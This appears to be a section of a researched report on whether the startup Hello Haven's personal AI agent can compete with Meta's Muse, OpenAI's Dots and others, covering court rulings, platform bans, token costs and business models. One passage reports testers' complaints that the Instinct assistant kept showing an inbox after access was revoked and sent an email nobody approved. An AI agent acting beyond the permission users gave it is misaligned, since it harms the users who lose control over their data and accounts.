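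The ruling depended on how Comet works. According to the passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser that contacts Amazon is on the user's computer. Haven's browser agent may work differently. A user who texts Haven and puts the phone away presumably expects the work to continue, so the browser probably runs on a server that Hello Haven or a supplier controls. If so, a company's computer would contact the shop, and Hello Haven would have a weaker claim to the same protection.

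It would then look more like the defendant in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit case. Power Ventures gathered people's social media accounts in one place with their permission. The court held that the company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The Perplexity judges distinguished that case without overruling it. They also limited their decision to the CFAA, a similar California law and the facts before them, and left other legal claims open.

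Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this accusation, the factual basis for the August ruling may change.

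Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and that Meta declined. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent can't see passwords. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object, since it sells advertising on pages that an agent can skip.

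For Haven's users, the contract argument may matter more than the hacking law. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from setting terms for its customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Lawsuits against individual shoppers seem unlikely, but a shop can suspend an account far more easily than it can sue. A customer whose agent ignores the shop's terms could lose access to past orders, stored credit and digital purchases.

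## Can a small company compete with Meta and OpenAI?

A small company can compete with Meta and OpenAI for people who want an assistant that isn't tied to one technology giant, but it can't match them on price or reach. Meta launched Muse nine days before Hello Haven announced Haven, and OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, twelve days after the Haven announcement. Both companies can lose money on an assistant for years. Hello Haven has $15 million, and each active user may cost it about as much as a typical subscription brings in.

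### The market Haven entered

The table compares Haven with its best-known rivals. A dash marks a detail missing from the news reports behind it.

| Product | Launch | Price to the user | Channels | Data it can use | Reported users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | September 8, 2026 | — | Chat app | Email, logins, calendar | Over 10 million accounts (October) |
| Dots (OpenAI) | September 29, 2026 | From $20 a month | ChatGPT, Slack, voice calls, CarPlay | Email, logins, calendar | — |
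| Grok Bot (SpaceX) | August 2026 | $30, $100 or $200 a month | — | Apps the user signs it in to | 800,000 paying users a week (October) |
| Instinct | Invite-only in August 2026 | — | Texts, email, phone calls | Email, messages, screen, audio, location | — |
| Rebuilt Siri (Apple) | Shown in June 2026 | Comes with the iPhone | Apple devices | Personal context on the device | — |
| Haven | Private beta in August 2026 | Free in May | Calls, texts, email, apps | Connected apps | Perhaps 140 to 12,000 a day |

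The user figures measure different things. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, which doesn't show how many still use them. SpaceX's number is smaller but counts paying users. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that SpaceX's number had doubled in a month, though businesses were the fastest-growing group of customers. The range for Haven is only an estimate from its published interaction count.

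On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots, its personal agents, to the $20 Plus plan, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Individuals had previously needed a Pro plan costing at least $100 a month. The change makes Dots a more direct threat to Hello Haven, because the many people who already pay for Plus can now try a personal agent at no extra cost. Hello Haven has to persuade them to pay for a second service or leave ChatGPT.

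The evidence on Instinct, a start-up's assistant, is weaker. *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (Heath, 2026) describes it as text-based and invitation-only. The reports of its data access and phone calls come from ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Axios article. The Grok Bot prices also come from an automated summary, Le Fil IA's *Elon Musk l'admet, le modèle économique de l'IA Grok est mort* (2026).

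The start-ups Town and Wabi also sell assistants. In *The AI Assistant Wars*, Siegler (2026) names Town and Instinct as early favourites among venture investors. Apple is further behind at running errands but has the iPhone. After Apple's June demonstration, Caswell (2026) asked in *Apple spent years rebuilding Siri* whether the market had already moved on. In September, Fried (2026) wrote in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* that Apple's AI "isn't really at the agent stage".

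Haven's list of features no longer sets it apart. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse books, buys and negotiates. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises a task very close to returning a pair of boots, in which the

 assistant notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, with approval, starts a refund request.

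### The case for an independent record

Hello Haven's main argument is about ownership. Chau said in the announcement, "The interface will keep changing. A person's context should not have to." The company's reasoning is that language models and devices change every few years, but the facts of a person's life mostly last, so the company that keeps those facts could stay useful whichever model or device succeeds.

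One advantage of independence is that Hello Haven can buy models from anyone. When Dots launched, OpenAI's large GPT-6 Astra model handled every task. By December OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, that it said did the harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of the cost. If Google or a Chinese laboratory releases the next model that offers better value, Hello Haven can switch that week, while OpenAI will probably keep using its own models.

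This advantage is limited, because OpenAI's customers in the same example got the cheaper model without switching companies. On quality and price, independence helps only when another company's model is much better or cheaper for a job than OpenAI's own. Independence also protects against losing a supplier. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a programming tool, with only a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. A company with several suppliers could have survived that more easily.

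A company can compete without owning a leading model. Apple turned to Google's Gemini models for its rebuilt Siri, though Apple could negotiate terms that a start-up can't.

The stronger argument is neutrality. A woman might use an iPhone, Gmail and a Microsoft work calendar, and her next phone might run Android. Hello Haven has no phone, mail service or shop of its own to favour. Its rivals also connect to other companies' services, but each has a reason to make its own services work best.

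Password managers offer some support for this idea. 1Password has survived as an independent company even though Apple and Google include password managers with their products. oaoage's *dots* (2026), from a Japanese news site, reports that Dots can log in to websites with details saved in 1Password. So OpenAI found it worthwhile to connect to an independent company's store of private data. But Dots can also use ChatGPT's own password manager, so OpenAI also competes with 1Password.

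### How much of the record could a rival rebuild?

The argument also depends on switching costs, the trouble and expense of moving to another product. A user who has spent three years correcting Haven's memory might not want to start again with Muse. However, much of an assistant's information about a user comes from their mailbox and calendar, and the user can give a new assistant access to both.

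If someone's emails, texts and calls come to 10,000 tokens a day, as in the earlier example of a busy life, five years of them would be about 18 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a rival could process them all for about $18. Writing out the facts and checking for duplicates would cost more, but even several times $18 would be a reasonable amount to pay for a long-term subscriber.

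A rival couldn't use this method to recover the calls Haven made, the corrections the user gave it or the user's standing instructions about spending and approval. Those may be a small part of the record, but they are the part a user would most dislike having to teach again. Hello Haven therefore has more to gain from corrections and completed errands than from storing more old emails.

Large companies also start with more data. Google holds years of mail, calendars and photos for many people. Meta's apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that 250 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice mode. These companies can offer an agent inside apps their customers already use, while Hello Haven has to find each customer and then ask for access.

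### Could users take their memories with them?

Data portability, the ability to move stored data to another service, both helps and threatens Hello Haven. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let users export their data continuously, including to another company they authorise. An independent assistant could build a new customer's memory from these exports. Companies also offer import tools voluntarily, as Google does for Gemini.

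The same ease of movement would let Haven's users leave. Where the GDPR applies, people can demand a machine-readable copy of data they provided. EU regulators' guidance extends this to data a service observed while they used it, but not to conclusions the company drew. Hello Haven might have to export "Ana eats fish now" but could keep its inference that Ana still avoids steakhouses. Even a full export wouldn't carry over the connectors, because users would have to authorise access to each mail service and shop again.

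If "a person's context should not have to" change, Hello Haven's users should be able to take their whole record, including dates, sources and corrections, to a competitor. But a record that users can move gives the company little protection from competition. Without that option, users would be replacing dependence on a large company with dependence on a small one that is more likely to close.

Letting users export all their data would probably still be the better choice. People may be more willing to confide in an assistant they can leave, and Hello Haven needs to gain their trust before it worries about keeping them. Siegler argues that messaging and unprompted suggestions will get people to try these products, but that they will stay only if the products remain useful. Hello Haven would also have to rely on that usefulness to keep its users.

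A small company won't necessarily treat its users well. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports testers' complaints that Instinct still showed one user's inbox hours after the user had revoked access, and at first refused to delete stored Gmail messages. It also says Instinct's terms claimed a perpetual licence to store users' data and train on it. The site exists to collect criticism of AI, so its account may be one-sided, but such terms would defeat the purpose of choosing an independent assistant.

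### Building on other companies' platforms

An independent assistant still depends on the companies that control how it reaches users. Webster (2026) warns in *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be the Smartphone* that "the phone you carry determines the AI you use." A phone's maker can give its own assistant a dedicated button, let it see what is on the screen and deny other assistants that access.

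Apple restricts other companies' access to iMessage. In December 2023 a small company, Beeper, released an Android app that connected to iMessage by imitating Apple's software. Apple blocked it within days, and after several repairs Beeper gave up before the end of the month. The European Commission decided in February 2024 that iMessage didn't fall under the Digital Markets Act's rules for the largest platforms, so Hello Haven can't rely on that law to get past Apple's limits on reading a user's messages. oaoage reports that even OpenAI lets only some Pro subscribers text Dots through iMessage and RCS, the successor to ordinary text messaging.

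WhatsApp is a clearer warning, because Meta allowed outside assistants on it and then banned them. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of its business service to ban companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant, effective January 15, 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers. Meta said the chatbots put an unexpected load on a system built for businesses, but the ban also left Meta's own assistant with much less competition on WhatsApp. It forced out ChatGPT, which OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used through the app.

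The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into the ban in early December 2025, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend it later that month. Brazil's authority followed in January. The maker of Poke, a small assistant that worked by text message, was among the companies that complained. In March 2026 Meta offered to let rival chatbots use WhatsApp in Europe for a year in return for a fee.

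A fee can exclude a small company almost as effectively as a ban. At an illustrative five cents per message, a company whose assistant sends each user 30 messages a day would owe $45 a month per user, more than twice the price of a $20 subscription. If an investigation takes two years, a company with only two years of cash may run out of money before the outcome can help it.

Connectors carry the same risk. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service, changed its terms to stop outside companies from exporting messages in bulk and keeping long-term copies. Search companies could still look up a message when a user asked for it, but couldn't build their own permanent index. Such a rule would hurt Haven more than an ordinary chatbot, because Haven mainly promises to remember what it has read. Amazon's block on Muse shows that shops can refuse agents too.

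Hello Haven works with more than 100 applications, which limits the damage from losing any one of them except Gmail. Some businesses may also be more welcoming to Hello Haven than to Meta, because it doesn't compete with them to sell advertising. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) argues that agents must prove they are helpful to businesses and safe for users. A start-up could do that by identifying its agent openly and bringing in orders, though a shop may see little reason to negotiate with a company that has a few thousand users.

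### What each user costs

A chatbot usually answers once and stops, but an agent may call a model dozens of times for one errand. Suppose a user has 30 interactions a day, each needing 20,000 tokens of instructions, retrieved memories, messages and replies. Over a 30-day month:

30 × 20,000 × 30 = 18 million tokens

At $1 per million, that costs $18 per user a month, or $2.16 million a year for 10,000 users. The $1 is an illustrative average, since providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

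Caching can cut the bill sharply. If many requests begin with the same text, such as Haven's instructions and a summary of the user's life, the provider can store the processed text and charge less to reuse it. Providers have commonly charged about a tenth of the normal price for text read from a cache. Short-lived caches work better for the steps of a single errand than for messages sent every half hour, because the cache may expire between messages.

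The table changes one assumption at a time, except in its last row. The expensive model costs seven times as much as the ordinary one, similar to the gap OpenAI reported between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Phone calls cost eight cents a minute, which is what SpaceX charges for its voice model.

| Assumption | Cost per user a month | Cost of 10,000 users a year |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens at $1 per million | $18.00 | $2.2 million |
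| 70% of tokens cached at a tenth of the price | $6.66 | $0.8 million |
| 10% of tokens go to the expensive model | $28.80 | $3.5 million |
| All tokens go to the expensive model | $126.00 | $15.1 million |
| An hour of phone calls added | $22.80 | $2.7 million |
| Caching and an hour of calls | $11.46 | $1.4 million |

In the most expensive case, serving 10,000 users would use up the whole funding round in a year. The software that picks a model for each step therefore matters as much to Hello Haven's survival as to the quality of its answers.

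Long errands on websites add to this cost. The best agent in *MyPCBench* took about 46 steps per task. If each step used 20,000 tokens, one errand would use 920,000 tokens and cost 92 cents, as much as a day and a half of ordinary interactions. Such an agent also needs a computer to run its browser. Each Dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud.

Apple normally keeps 30% of a subscription sold inside an app during its first year, or 15% for small developers. Ten thousand subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in $2.4 million a year, above the $1 million limit for the lower rate. A 30% commission would leave $14 of each monthly payment, so Hello Haven would lose $4 a month on each user in the first row of the table and make $2.54 in the last. Selling subscriptions on its own website would improve both results, but the company would still have to pay for staff, support and marketing.

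Averages also obscure heavy users, who are the most likely to subscribe. Osmonbekov reports that Elon Musk called the cost of serving Grok Bot "unsustainably high relative to revenue" in reply to a user whose allowance had run out four days early. These customers were paying for plans that cost more than Plus. SpaceX can cover such losses from its other businesses while it looks for savings.

Free users are more dangerous for a start-up than for a large company. If Hello Haven employs 20 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, it spends $5 million a year on staff. If each free user also costs $18 a month to serve, its $15 million would last about 25 months with 10,000 free users and less than seven months with 100,000. Rapid growth before Hello Haven has a way to charge could therefore put the company out of business sooner than slow growth would.

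Falling prices should help. Osmonbekov reports that Meta expects Muse to use computing ten times more efficiently within a year. If Hello Haven's suppliers achieved the same and passed on the savings, $18 would become $1.80. But rivals would save too, and might then include their agents in cheaper plans. Users may also give a cheaper agent more to do. Musk said that Grok Bot's customers were using it more each week.

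### Who pays, and what do they want?

Hello Haven has to choose who pays for all this, and each choice gives it a reason to act against its users in some situations:

| Source of money | Conflict with the user |
|---|---|
| Subscription from the user | Every errand costs money, so the company gains if people do less or accept a weaker model |
| Commission from a shop | A purchase earns money, while a return or a cheaper alternative loses it |
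| Fee from an employer | The employer may want to see a record that includes private matters |
| Advertising | The most valuable facts for advertisers are the ones users most want to protect |

Subscriptions have the mildest conflict, since a user who gets poor service can cancel. The company could also publish a monthly allowance or charge for long errands, so it doesn't have to save money by quietly lowering quality. But charging per errand might put off the people with ADHD Addante says he built the product for, because they would have to decide each time whether a task was worth paying for.

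Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a commission when its Muse agent helps complete a sale. According to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do. Constantin reports that Meta has also promised to keep Muse conversations separate from advertising, a promise that a sales commission wouldn't break.

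At a 5% commission, Hello Haven would need each user to spend $360 a month to cover $18 of running costs. Many families spend that much online, but a shop will pay the commission only if it believes the agent brought the sale. When a user returns a pair of boots, the shop would normally take the commission back, and Haven would still have to pay for the phone call it made to arrange the return. A company that earned only commission would therefore be tempted to improve buying and neglect returns.

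An employer might pay for an assistant that saves its staff time, and selling to one company can bring in hundreds of users. But Hello Haven promises to bring everything together in one memory, and selling to employers would require it to separate work from private life within that memory. A manager shouldn't have access to records of a worker's therapy appointments, job applications and family, and the worker needs to keep the personal part after leaving the company.

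Hello Haven would be weakest in advertising, because ads would test its privacy promises and Meta already has the advertisers and sales staff. Subscriptions make the most sense for a company whose best argument is neutrality, provided it can get the running cost well below $14.

### What happened to earlier assistants

Many companies have tried to sell an independent assistant. These six are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, and companies seldom give a full account of why they sold or closed:

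| Assistant | Began | What happened | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | February 2010, as an iPhone app | Apple bought it in April 2010 | Apple wanted it built into the iPhone |
| x.ai, a meeting scheduler unrelated to Musk's xAI | 2014 | An events company bought it in 2021 and closed the service | The buyer wanted its scheduling technology |
| Pi, by Inflection AI | May 2023 | Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff in March 2024 | High computing costs and no clear way to pay for them |
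| Humane's AI Pin | April 2024 | HP bought most of the company's assets in February 2025 | Poor reviews and weak sales of a $699 device |
| Dot, by New Computer | June 2024 | Closed in October 2025 | The founders said their visions had diverged |
| Poke | September 2025 | Cognition, a maker of coding agents, had bought it by August 2026 | Unclear, though WhatsApp's ban had threatened one of its channels |

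None of the six is still both independent and focused on consumers. Pi is a particularly uncomfortable comparison because it had about 6 million monthly users, by Inflection's count, and the company had raised over $1 billion, but popularity without revenue didn't keep it independent. Poke is closest to Haven in design and size, and its maker also started with $15 million.

The older failures are weaker evidence against small companies than they look. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, blames the long history of failed assistants mainly on technology that worked in demonstrations and then broke. Large companies failed too, including Microsoft with Clippy and Cortana, so independence wasn't the cause. Today's models can complete many of the tasks those products couldn't. They have done less to solve the problems of computing costs and access to other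 companies' platforms, which hurt Pi and threatened Poke.

Other independent companies have survived alongside free products from much larger ones. Dropbox, which stores files online, still had about 18 million paying users in 2025, more than a decade after Apple and Google began offering similar storage. But storing a file costs very little, and Dropbox had millions of users before either rival started. Haven entered a market where Meta gained 10 million accounts in six weeks.

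Most of these companies were sold, which can be good for founders and investors but can also remove the reason users chose the product. Siri's founders had planned Android and BlackBerry versions, but Apple cancelled both after buying the company.
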